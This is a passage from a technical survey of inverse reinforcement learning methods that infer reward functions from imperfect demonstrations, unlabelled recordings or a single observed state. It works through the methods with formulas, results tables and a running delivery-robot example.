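If each route has its own adjustable return, the pairwise loss is lowest when each return equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares, plus a constant. The table uses the constant that makes the short route's return zero. The reward ranks the crash below the long route, although the demonstrator never took either. That ranking comes from running the clone with noise and assuming that noise makes the results worse.

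As with maximum entropy IRL, the learned returns are spaced wrongly. The long route's return is halfway between the other two, when it should be a fifth of the way from the higher to the lower, so an agent would again prefer the shortcut that crashes 30% of the time.

### The theory behind the ranking

Brown and colleagues proved that a reward can make an expert's policy optimal and still give a poor policy the same value as a terrible one. In their example, three actions lead to three end states with rewards of 1, 0 and 0, the same rewards that marked only the best of the delivery robot's routes. If someone ranks the three trajectories, any reward that respects the ranking must score the poor one above the terrible one.

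But noise would not separate the other two states in this example, because both are one random action away. They turn up equally often at every noise level, so D-REX gives them the same reward. In the junction example, D-REX could separate the two bad routes only because one took more mistakes to reach than the other.

A second result concerns how fast comparisons reduce ambiguity. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison rules out the weights that would reverse it, and a random comparison rules out about half of those remaining. To remove $x$ per cent of the candidates takes

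$$k = \log_2\frac{1}{1 - x/100}$$

comparisons. For 99% this is 6.6, so seven are enough. This is less impressive than it sounds when there are many weights. The Atari reward networks ended in a layer of 64 units, and so had 64 final weights. Seven comparisons restrict at most seven directions in that space and leave the other 57 free. The result also assumes that the comparisons are correct and random, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample random comparisons under the true reward in practice.

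They also gave a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator. Let $J(\pi^*)$ be the best possible expected return and $J(D)$ the average return of the demonstrations, both under the true reward. If the absolute values of the learned weights sum to at most 1, the new policy is certain to do better than the demonstrations when

$$J(\pi^*) - J(D) \;>\; \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

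Here $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference in any feature's discounted total between the new policy and the optimal one, and $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward for any state. If $\epsilon_\Phi$ is 0.5, $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is 0.05 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the demonstrator must fall short of the optimum by more than 1.5. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the shortfall must exceed 10.5, because small errors add up over a longer future. Since the condition requires a minimum shortfall, poor demonstrators are easier to beat. A designer can't check the condition without knowing the true reward, so it is more useful for explaining success afterwards than for predicting it.

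### Nine tasks in 2019

Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on two simulated robots and seven Atari games. The table compares its true scores with those of the best demonstration, GAIL (the adversarial imitation method), and an agent that received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed in the game.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | GAIL | 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | 2,700 | – |
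| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | 85 | – |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,778 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 0.3 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 62 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −3.4 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 738 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 554 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 365 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, which imitation methods had rarely managed without extra information. It failed on Pong, and GAIL did better on Hopper. The Q*bert score comes from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points, so it is poor evidence that the learned reward captured the demonstrator's intent.

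The last column shows that rewarding survival alone was enough to beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert. The results in Enduro and Seaquest are more convincing evidence for D-REX, because an agent can survive indefinitely in those games by doing nothing, yet D-REX still learned to play.

Without extra examples, the learned reward function often gave a small reward for staying alive, and some agents sat at the start screen collecting it. To fix this, Brown and colleagues added four recordings of doing nothing for each game and ranked them last. They acknowledge that this builds in some knowledge of the task. They also hid the score and other reward-related parts of the screen from the reward network, and reported the best of three training runs as measured by the true score. The demonstrators were agents partly trained on the true reward, so the data contained the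 mistakes of a half-trained program rather than a person's.

### Does more noise mean worse behaviour?

The ranking depends on the assumption that more noise makes performance worse. In the experiments this was roughly true on average, with performance falling towards that of random play. For the robot tasks, D-REX also discarded pairs of runs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, because those were the most likely to be in the wrong order.

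There was an exception at the low end of the noise range. Atari clones with no randomness often got stuck. In Breakout, for instance, a clone might lose the ball and never press the button to launch another. Brown and colleagues found that most games needed some noise, so they set the lowest level to 2%.

Their theoretical argument is based on the number of mistakes. If the clone picks the best action with probability $p$, and random actions are almost always wrong, then a run of $T$ steps with noise $\epsilon$ contains about $T(1 - p(1-\epsilon))$ mistakes. For 1,000 steps and $p = 0.6$, this rises from 400 without noise to 700 at 50% noise and 1,000 at full noise. The calculation assumes that one action is best in each state and that states don't depend on each other. To allow for mistakes that compound, they add an upper bound on the loss that rises with noise, though this doesn't prove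 that the loss itself rises.

Even if more noise always means worse behaviour on average, the reward D-REX learns can rank bad outcomes in the wrong order. D-REX ranks outcomes by how many mistakes they take, and many serious accidents take only one. In the junction example, suppose one wrong turn causes the crash and two lead to the long route. The average true return still falls with noise, from 6.36 at 20% to −1 at 100%, but the crash now gets a higher learned return (−2.20) than the long route (−4.39).

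### Regression on the noise level

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, objected that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. If the total rewards of the best and worst of three runs are held fixed, the pairwise loss is lowest when the middle run's total is halfway between them. Runs with 0%, 1% and 100% noise would therefore get the same totals as runs with 0%, 50% and 100%, although 1% noise usually does little harm.

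To measure how performance falls as noise increases, they added noise to well-trained policies on five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks. An S-shaped curve fitted the results with an average $R^2$ of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect fit), against 0.812 for D-REX's assumption. The steep part of the curve came at different noise levels in different tasks, so no fixed curve would fit them all.

Their method, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), estimates the curve without the true reward:

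1. Run AIRL, the adversarial method that separates reward from shaping, on the poor demonstrations. This gives a first policy and a first reward.
2. Add noise to the policy, and total the first reward over each run.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve $\sigma(\epsilon)$ to these totals, which smooths out much of the first reward's error.
4. Train a new reward network so that the total for each run at noise level $\epsilon$ is close to $\sigma(\epsilon)$, by minimising the squared difference.
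5. Train a policy on the new reward.

AIRL's reward is most reliable for behaviour similar to the current policy's, and noisy runs are quite different from that behaviour. Chen and colleagues therefore also added noise to the learner during AIRL training and called this variant Noisy-AIRL. The next table shows the correlation between learned and true returns on three simulated robots.

| Task | D-REX with cloned runs | D-REX with Noisy-AIRL runs | SSRR with Noisy-AIRL runs |
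|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

The middle column separates the effects of the two changes. On Hopper, better runs account for nearly all of the gain. On Ant, better runs made D-REX worse, and the gain came from the regression. Policies trained on SSRR's rewards earned 2.6 to 3.4 times as much as the demonstrations, compared with 1.4 to 1.9 times for D-REX. For both methods, though, Chen and colleagues trained five rewards and kept the one that correlated best with the true reward, which a designer without the true reward couldn't do.

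They also taught a robot arm a topspin shot in table tennis from five weak demonstrations. The arm succeeded in 75% of its attempts, and its successful shots travelled 32% faster than the demonstrated ones.

SSRR improves the spacing between noise levels, but every run at a level gets the same target, however it turned out. In the version of the junction example where one wrong turn causes the crash, suppose the curve is exactly right, with targets of 6.36 at 20% noise and −1 at 100%. With equal numbers of runs at both levels, the regression gives the short route 4.6, the crash 0.9 and the long route −0.7, so the crash still ranks above the long route.

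A year later, the same team described related problems in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021). They pointed out that the damage from noise depends on whether it occurs at a critical moment, and that noisy runs may cover only a limited range of bad behaviour. The team replaced random noise with systematic ways of degrading a policy, and got comparable or better correlations with the true reward.

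### Comparing demonstrators with each other

People's mistakes are seldom random. A driver may handle motorways well but always misjudge roundabouts. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that real errors are systematic in this way, and that in complex domains performance may not fall steadily as noise increases. They also object that D-REX fixes its reward before training the new policy, which then reaches states that the reward was not trained on.

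LEOS-IL uses differences between demonstrators instead of noise. It assumes that all demonstrators mix the same two policies, an optimal one and an unknown inferior one, in different proportions. A demonstrator's expertise is the share of their recorded state-action pairs that come from the optimal policy.

Suppose two drivers provide equal amounts of data and have expertise of 90% and 10%, meaning the share of their actions that are good. A good action comes from the first driver 90% of the time, and a bad one 10% of the time. A classifier trained to predict which driver produced each action therefore also learns which actions are good, if the drivers' expertise is known. LEOS-IL starts with random estimates of expertise, trains the classifier, updates each driver's estimate by counting how many of their actions the classifier scores as good, and repeats.

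The recordings alone don't determine which group of actions is the good one. Swapping good and bad, so that the first driver has 10% expertise and the second 90%, leaves the recordings exactly the same. This is the reversed reward from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in a simpler setting. LEOS-IL identifies the good group by having an expert check a few actions. Pan and colleagues used five checks in the main experiments and found that one worked about as well.

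The resulting score is the reward for training a new policy. During training, LEOS-IL adds the agent's own behaviour to the bad examples and relabels the best-scoring demonstrations as good. In the harder test, six simulated demonstrators had expertise of only 5% to 15%. On the Ant robot, LEOS-IL earned 5,932, while the best competing method that used the same mixed data earned 1,473. GAIL earned 5,542 when trained on only the optimal actions. The comparison left out T-REX and D-REX.

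This is a strong result for policy learning, but the test favoured the method. Pan and colleagues built the data by mixing actions from two policies, as the method assumes. They also set the method to relabel 10% of the demonstrations as good, which was the true fraction. When this setting was 20%, the Ant score fell to 1,757.

The reward is also poor at distinguishing one bad action from another. It estimates how likely an action is to come from the optimal policy. If the estimate is exact, every action that the optimal policy never takes earns zero, so a slow delivery and a crash would again get the same reward.

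### Declared limits on regret

Kim and colleagues avoid both noise and assumptions about how mistakes arise. For each demonstrator $k$, someone declares a limit $\epsilon_k$ on the demonstrator's regret. Let $d_k$ list how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted and the total scaled to 1. If the vector $r$ lists the rewards, the demonstrator's return on this scale is $r \cdot d_k$, and the declaration means that

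$$r\cdot(d - d_k) \;\le\; \epsilon_k \quad\text{for the frequencies } d \text{ of every possible policy.}$$

Each inequality is linear in $r$. A reward must satisfy the inequalities for all demonstrators, so the feasible reward set is the intersection of the sets for each demonstrator. Rewards must also be non-negative and sum to 1, because otherwise shrinking them enough would satisfy any limit.

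Suppose the true rewards are 1 for the short route and 0 for the long route and the crash. One demonstrator alternates between the short and long routes, and another between the short route and the crash. Each has a regret of 0.5 and declares it. The first demonstrator's limit alone would allow a reward function that gives 1 only to the long route. Under that function the second demonstrator's regret would be 1, so the second limit excludes it. Similarly, the first limit excludes a function that gives 1 only to the crash.

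Together, the first two demonstrators still allow a reward of 0 for the short route and 0.5 for each of the others. A third demonstrator who takes the short route 80% of the time, with a declared limit of 0.2, would rule this out too. Adding more demonstrators can never rule out the constant reward.

More demonstrators can only shrink the set. Kim and colleagues give two conditions under which it shrinks far enough that the truly optimal policy has a regret of at most $\delta$ under every remaining reward. In the first, some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their declared limits are small. The second requires coverage instead of an expert. For every reward under which the optimal policy would have a regret above $\delta$, some demonstrator must expose the error, in the following sense:

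- There is a reward that makes the optimal policy optimal and puts this demonstrator's regret within $\delta$ of the declared limit, without exceeding it.
- Moving from that reward to the wrong one increases the optimal policy's lead over this demonstrator, which pushes the demonstrator over the limit.

A finite number of demonstrators can satisfy this condition even if none is close to optimal. But it refers to the unknown optimal policy, so nobody can verify it from the recordings. The condition also doesn't determine the order of worse policies, and a constant reward meets the guarantee perfectly.

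Kim and colleagues choose the reward in the set that gives the demonstrators the largest average lead over a baseline policy, such as random actions. This rules out the constant reward whenever some reward in the set gives the demonstrators a lead. Like D-REX, the method requires a policy known to behave worse than the demonstrators. Anyone who knows how much better one demonstrator is than another can add that as a further linear constraint.

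### Two counterexamples

Kim and colleagues also show how the older methods can fail when demonstrators are imperfect. In one example for maximum entropy IRL, one demonstrator chooses the better of two actions 90% of the time, and nine always choose the worse one. The nine have declared limits of 1, which guarantee nothing about their behaviour, so the feasible-set method ignores them. Maximum entropy IRL fits the pooled behaviour, in which the better action makes up 9% of choices, so it gives the worse action the higher reward. Assuming that the nine are more random reduces their influence, but enough such demonstrators would still produce the same result.

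The counterexample for ranking methods has three actions, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. One demonstrator always takes the first action, two almost always take the second, and one always takes the third. The three comparisons correctly rank each of the first three demonstrators above the last. Since two of these comparisons favour the second action, only one favours the first, and the rewards must sum to 1, the pairwise loss is lowest when the second action gets all of the reward. The first action, which is optimal, then gets none, even though the data include a demonstrator who always takes it.

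This example is less damaging to D-REX than Kim and colleagues suggest. It leaves out the comparisons between the first demonstrator and the two who prefer the second action. With those two comparisons added, the loss is lowest when the first action gets all the reward, as it should. D-REX compares runs from different noise levels throughout its range, so it would not normally leave out such a large part of the ranking. The counterexample is more worrying for human rankings, where people may compare only some of the pairs.

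### Portals and arithmetic tools

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. In one experiment, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to an expert who knew all 20. In a second experiment, each demonstrator knew just one portal, different from everyone else's. The table shows the regret of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward, where zero is ideal.

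| Demonstrators | Feasible set, 1 demonstrator | Feasible set, 20 | Maximum entropy, 1 | Maximum entropy, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second row supports the claim about coverage. Twenty demonstrators who each knew one portal were together almost as useful as a group that included an expert, while maximum entropy IRL learned hardly anything from the extra data.

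The language-model experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to score answers to arithmetic questions. A correct answer was a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators used one tool correctly and wrote a placeholder wherever another tool was needed. After training on one demonstrator, the model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool 64% of the time, and this rose to 75% with all five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

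This comes closer to a test of ranking, because it compares a good answer with a slightly worse one. But it doesn't show whether the reward would rank an answer with one mistake above an answer with four.

The declared limits are a form of supervision. Instead of judging which of two trajectories is better, someone must judge how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour, which may be harder. A limit that is too low can exclude the true reward, and one that is too high excludes almost nothing. The experiments used 0.1 for every demonstrator, from those who knew one portal to the one who knew all 20, so rough limits can work. If nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on validation data, which requires some way to recognise good performance.

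## From 2019 to 2025, rewards from a few good examples, unlabelled recordings or a single observed state

Picking out a few clearly good recordings and leaving the rest unsorted takes less judgement than declaring a limit on regret, which requires judging every demonstrator. A robotics laboratory may have thousands of old recordings made by people, scripts and half-trained agents, some successful and some not. Several methods learn a reward from such a collection. Most rely on offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings without letting the agent practise, and which needs a reward for every recorded step.

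### Contrasting good recordings with unsorted ones

Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, supplied the missing rewards with a classifier. Their method, ORIL, has three steps:

1. Train a network $R(s)$ to output 1 for states from the good recordings and 0 for states from the unlabelled ones, by minimising $$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[-\log R(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}[-\log(1-R(s))].$$
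2. Use $R(s)$ as the reward for every step of every recording.
3. Train a policy offline. It copies a recorded action only if that action seems likely to earn more reward than the policy's own choice.

The classifier works like GAIL's discriminator, but it compares the good recordings with old unlabelled ones instead of the learner's own attempts. Its ideal output is again $p/(p+u)$, where $p$ and $u$ are a state's frequencies in the good and the unlabelled recordings. Suppose all the good recordings show the delivery robot taking the short route, while the unlabelled trips are 50% short route, 25% long route and 25% crashes. If we treat each route as one state, the short route gets $1/1.5 = 0.67$ and the other two get 0. The short-route trips in the unlabelled set lower that route's reward, but it is still the highest. The long route and the crash tie, as they did under earlier methods,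 because the good recordings contain neither.

With finite data, a large network can also memorise each good recording, since no two camera recordings are identical. It can then reduce the loss to zero by outputting 1 for those recordings and 0 for everything else, so successful trips in the unlabelled set get the same reward as crashes. Xu and Denil saw this kind of memorising in GAIL. The discriminator kept scoring its training demonstrations as successes, but as training continued it gave lower and lower scores to expert demonstrations it had not seen.

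### The positive-unlabelled correction

ORIL borrows the correction that Xu and Denil applied to GAIL. It comes from positive-unlabelled (PU) learning, which trains classifiers from positive examples and an unsorted mixture. Let $\eta$ be the share of successes in the unlabelled data. If someone had labelled the failures, the loss would be

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[-\log R] + (1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{failures}}[-\log(1-R)].$$

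Nobody has labelled them, but the unlabelled set mixes successes and failures in known proportions, so

$$(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{failures}}[-\log(1-R)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}[-\log(1-R)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[-\log(1-R)].$$

The last term is the part of the penalty that should come from successes.

For example, suppose there are two good trips and four unlabelled ones. Two of the unlabelled trips succeeded and two crashed, so $\eta = 0.5$. One classifier recognises success, and gives 0.9 to all four successful trips and 0.1 to the two crashes. Another has memorised the two good trips, and gives 0.9 to them and 0.1 to all four unlabelled trips.

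| Classifier | Uncorrected loss | Estimated penalty from failures | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises success | 1.31 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Has memorised the good recordings | 0.21 | −1.05 | −0.99 |

Both losses are lower with memorising, and by the same margin, so the subtraction alone doesn't help. But it does expose the problem, because the estimated penalty from failures is negative and the true penalty can't be. The estimate is negative only because the second classifier treats the good recordings differently from equally good unlabelled ones. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) therefore keeps this estimate from falling below zero.

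In Xu and Denil's version, if the estimate falls too far below zero, the next training step raises it. The memorising classifier can raise it by giving about half of the unlabelled trips high scores. The formula doesn't determine which half, and Xu and Denil note that this depends on how the network generalises. Researchers are still working on the method. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) looks for a better estimator for data where one class is much rarer and some positive examples are hard to tell from negative ones.

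The value of $\eta$ is an assumption, and errors in the two directions have different effects. Suppose half of the unlabelled trips succeeded:

- If the designer assumes 20%, too little is subtracted. The ideal score for a successful trip falls from 1 to 0.4, which is still above a crash but looks like a failure.
- If the designer assumes 80%, too much is subtracted. The floor then pushes the classifier to find successes that don't exist, so crashes get high scores too.

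Xu and Denil found that, on a simulated lifting task, low values made the discriminator classify everything as failure, high values made it classify everything as success, and 0.5 worked best.

### ORIL's results and the choice of good examples

Żołna and colleagues tested ORIL on four tasks with a simulated robot arm, using camera images. Each task had 8,000 recordings, about a quarter of them successful, and ORIL received 161 to 298 of the successful ones as good examples. The scores below are returns under the true reward.

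| Task | Cloning the good recordings | 1 for good recordings, 0 for the rest | Classifier | Classifier with PU correction | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put in box | 180 | 302 | 303 | 305 | 325 |
| Insert | 139 | 100 | 241 | 260 | 302 |
| Slide | 181 | 58 | 173 | 214 | 312 |
| Stack banana | 129 | 208 | 232 | 257 | 300 |

The second column of scores shows what a classifier that had completely memorised its training examples would achieve. Such a classifier did well on the box task but worse than cloning on two others. The PU correction improved on the plain classifier by 2 to 41 points. Żołna and colleagues also protected both classifiers against memorising by randomly altering the training images and withholding half of the unlabelled recordings from the reward network. They set $\eta$ to 0.5 on every task, well above the true share of successful recordings, so the method tolerated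 some error in that value. Their published algorithm doesn't include the floor.

The only choice left to people is which recordings count as good. In these experiments, the researchers used the true reward instead of human judgement to find successful recordings, and drew the examples from those. A laboratory without the true reward would need someone to watch the recordings.

A good recording contains many moments that are not themselves good, such as those before the arm has touched anything. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) labelled the early part of each good recording 0 and the later part 1. They then split the data in two, trained a classifier on each half, and used each classifier to relabel the other half. This was consistently among the best methods that used only a set of successful recordings, though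 someone still had to choose when the labels change from 0 to 1. They also found that an imperfect reward could produce a useful policy, so a policy's score is weak evidence that the reward is right.

### Rewards from resemblance

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, avoided training a classifier. Their method, OTR, rewards each recorded state for its resemblance to an expert recording. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one arrangement to another at the lowest cost. Each of the $T$ states in an unlabelled recording supplies $1/T$ of the material, and each of the $T'$ expert states must receive $1/T'$. If $c$ measures the distance between two states and $\mu^*$ is the cheapest plan, the reward for state $s_t$ is the negative cost of moving its share:

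$$r(s_t) = -\sum_{t'=1}^{T'} c(s_t, s^e_{t'})\,\mu^*_{t,t'}.$$

Luo and colleagues tested OTR on nine datasets of recordings of simulated walking, hopping and running robots. With one expert recording, OTR's scores totalled 685.5, compared with 692.4 for the true reward and 588.5 for ORIL. With ten expert recordings, OTR reached 694.3 and ORIL 618.3. ORIL did better on some datasets but scored only 29.7 on one hopping dataset, where OTR scored 93.2. On another hopping dataset, OTR's rewards also followed the true returns more closely than ORIL's.

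People still have to choose the expert recording and the distance measure. Luo and colleagues chose the recording with the highest true return and measured distance by the angle between state vectors.

Resembling an expert is also different from performing well. Suppose the expert recording shows the delivery robot at ten points one kilometre apart along the short route. The long route runs one kilometre to the side for eight of those points, so its average distance from the recording is at least 0.8 km. A trip that follows the short route but crashes at the ninth point is off only at the tenth, by one kilometre, so its average distance is 0.1 km. The crash therefore gets a much higher reward than the long route, unless the designer's distance measure includes damage to the robot.

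### Is optimal transport necessary?

Dong, Omori and Ross (2025), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, compared optimal transport with simpler distances. The nearest-point rule sets each state's reward to the negative of its distance from the closest expert state. Segment matching divides the expert recording into consecutive pieces and compares each state only with the piece from the same stage of the episode, which assumes the agent moves at about the expert's speed. They also included a version of optimal transport that limits matches to nearby times.

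A short trip shows how the rules differ. The expert starts at the depot (0 km), passes the halfway point (1 km) and reaches the customer (2 km). The table gives the average distance under each rule, so lower numbers mean higher rewards.

| Recording | Nearest point | Optimal transport | Segment matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the expert | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays at the depot | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Starts at the customer and drives to the depot | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

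The nearest-point rule gives the same reward to a robot that never moves as to one that makes the delivery. Optimal transport separates the two because it must match every expert state, but it ignores the order of those states, so a robot that drives the route backwards also gets full reward.

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on 23 offline datasets, using one expert recording for each, and on nine online manipulation tasks, using two expert recordings for each. They used a second, stronger learning algorithm on the walking and running data. The first four rows below show average normalised scores, and the last row shows average success rates as percentages.

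| Setting | True reward | Nearest point | Optimal transport | Time-limited transport | Segment matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (9) | 78.8 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| Same data, stronger learner | 88.5 | 84.2 | 83.6 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| Robot hand (8) | 18.5 | 16.1 | 17.1 | 17.5 | 16.7 |
| Mazes (6) | 65.1 | 67.3 | 64.2 | 63.8 | 64.0 |
| Online manipulation (9) | 20.8 | 0 | 43.5 | 50.0 | 45.9 |

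Offline, the nearest-point rule did about as well as the more complicated optimal transport. With the stronger learner, training on any of the learned rewards scored four to five points lower than training on the true reward. Earlier claims that such rewards match the true one may therefore be partly due to learners too weak to benefit from the difference. Even the learned-reward results depended on the true reward, because with the stronger learner Dong and colleagues tried a grid of settings for each rule and reported the one that scored best on it.

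In online training, where the agent explores for itself, the nearest-point rule never succeeded. Dong and colleagues explain that it can give high rewards to states near the wrong part of the expert recording, such as the start. The agent can then collect these rewards without making progress. Smoothing rewards over time raised the segment-matching rule's success rate to 48.8%. The true reward did poorly online because it was sparse.

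As the number of expert recordings rose from 1 to 20 in the offline tests, scores fell for the two rules that ignore time but not for the two that use it. More expert recordings contain more states that another recording can resemble at the wrong moment.

### Inferring a reward from one observed state

The state of people's surroundings is also evidence of what they want. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) give the example of a robot that finds an unbroken vase in a room where Alice has been walking. The intact vase suggests that Alice cares about it, because otherwise she would probably have broken it by now. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) makes the same point with a clean carpet next to a paved path, and treats the observed state as one of many kinds of human choice that reveal a reward.

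Suppose there are two equally quick ways across the room, one of which breaks the vase. The vase has about a 0.1% chance of surviving ten crossings if Alice is indifferent to it, but almost certainly survives if she cares about it. Finding it intact is therefore about 1,000 times as likely if she cares.

The 2019 method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), adds up the probability of every past that could have led to the observed state $s_0$. It then looks for the reward weights $\theta$ that make this state most probable, assuming that the person, Alice, was Boltzmann-rational. On small grids, a robot told only to reach a door avoided a vase, and another with no instructions inferred from a basket of apples that it should pick more. When the vase was far from any path Alice would have taken, finding it intact was no evidence of what she wanted, and the robot broke it. In another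 test, Alice had used a battery to keep a toy train running. RLSP inferred that she wanted the train to run but also that she disliked batteries, because both explanations fit what it observed.

Considering every possible past is feasible only in tiny environments. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, sampled likely pasts instead. Their method, Deep RLSP, needs a simulator and works as follows:

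1. Record some behaviour, usually random actions, and train a network to summarise each state as a list of features $\phi(s)$.
2. Train one network to guess which action led to a given state, and another to guess the state before that action.
3. Starting from $s_0$, alternate between the two networks to simulate up to ten steps backwards.
4. Starting from the earliest state reached, run the current policy forwards for the same number of steps.
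5. Raise the reward for features that are more common in the backward runs, lower it for those more common in the forward runs, retrain the policy and repeat.

The update is an estimate of

$$\nabla_\theta \log p(s_0\mid\theta) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{backward}}\Big[\sum_t \phi(s_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{forward}}\Big[\sum_t \phi(s_t)\Big].$$

This is the maximum entropy IRL gradient with an inferred past in place of a demonstration. If the current reward is higher when the vase is broken, the forward runs break it, but the backward runs can't because the vase is still intact at the end. The update then lowers the reward for a broken vase. The reward is a weighted sum of features because one state contains too little information to train a reward network, which might just learn to output 1 for $s_0$ and 0 for everything else.

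### The balancing cheetah

Lindner and colleagues took single states from policies trained on the true reward, inferred a reward from each, and trained a new policy on it. They compared this method with two others. One rewards features similar to those of the observed state, without simulating the past. The other, GAIL, also received the action and the next state. The table shows returns under the true reward.

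| Task | Trained on true reward | Deep RLSP | Similar features | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopping, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

Deep RLSP learned something useful on every task, but the simpler reward did better on three of the four. The states included the speed of each joint, so a single state from a running cheetah gave a lot of information about the task.

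Simulating the past mattered more for an unusual skill, balancing the cheetah on its front leg while moving slowly forward. From one state, Deep RLSP learned to balance on one leg and hop forward, although it was more erratic than the original and sometimes fell over. Lindner and Shah (2021) acknowledge in a blog post about the work, *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, that its cheetah also sometimes touched the ground with its head. The similar-features reward produced nothing like the skill. GAIL learned from one transition to balance on the front leg and head but barely moved, and with 10 or 50 transitions it didn't balance at all. These were early results in a simple simulation, and the researchers judged them by watching videos because their numerical comparison was inconclusive.

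The balancing policy came from the joint training, in which the policy trains only briefly between reward updates. When Lindner and colleagues trained a policy for longer on the finished reward, the cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips. The reward could therefore guide a weakly optimised policy, but it didn't reliably rank balancing above the behaviours that stronger optimisation produced.

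Deep RLSP assumes that one roughly rational agent has already shaped the state towards its own goals. This was true in the experiments because the states came from trained policies. It is less true of a room that is messy because its owner has been too busy to clean it, or of an office whose layout reflects many people's compromises. Someone must also decide which state to give the method, and when. Random actions alone did not always produce adequate background data. For example, a pole falls so quickly under random actions that the researchers added recordings from an expert that could already balance it.

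## In 2023, extracting a reward from the difference between two generative models

The methods so far learn a reward from recordings. Researchers also use recordings to train generative models, which produce new trajectories similar to the recorded ones. In *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023) learned a reward from the difference between two such models, one of ordinary behaviour and one of expert behaviour.

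### Noise and scores

A diffusion model generates data by removing noise. Image generators made the technique famous, but the data can be any list of numbers, including the states and actions of a trajectory. Training starts by adding random noise to real examples. In a common version,

$$x_t = x_0 + \sigma_t\,\varepsilon,$$

where $x_0$ is the example, $\varepsilon$ is noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\sigma_t$ is the noise level. The level rises with $t$ until the noise hides the example completely. A neural network receives $x_t$ and learns to predict $\varepsilon$. To generate something new, the computer starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove a little at a time.

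A network that predicts the noise as well as possible has also learned the score,

$$s(x,t) = \nabla_x \log p_t(x),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability density of the noisy examples. The best prediction of the noise is the score times $-\sigma_t$. The score points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. For example, if the data are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the log density without noise is $-x^2/2$ plus a constant, and the score is $-x$. A value of 3 gets a push of −3, back towards the common values near 0.

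Learning the score doesn't require the normaliser $Z$ from maximum entropy IRL, because $\log Z$ is the same for every trajectory, so its gradient with respect to the trajectory is zero.

### Steering a model with a second function

Suppose we want the model to produce only examples with some property $y$, such as images that contain a dog. By Bayes' rule,

$$\nabla_x \log p_t(x \mid y) = \nabla_x \log p_t(x) + \nabla_x \log p_t(y \mid x).$$

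The first term on the right is the score, which the model already provides. The second is the gradient of a classifier that estimates how likely $x$ is to have the property. Adding this gradient at every step steers the model without retraining it. This technique is called classifier guidance, and it usually includes a multiplier, the guidance scale, that sets how strongly the classifier steers the model.

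A reward function can replace the classifier. Diffuser, a planning method that Janner and colleagues introduced in 2022, generates a trajectory of future states and actions under the influence of a reward, carries out the first action and then plans again. If the unsteered model produces trajectory $\tau$ with probability $p(\tau)$, ideal steering with the return $R(\tau)$ changes this to

$$p_{\text{steered}}(\tau) \;\propto\; p(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)}.$$

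*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (2025) defines the goal of steering the same way. If the unsteered model made all trajectories equally likely, this definition would be the maximum entropy formula.

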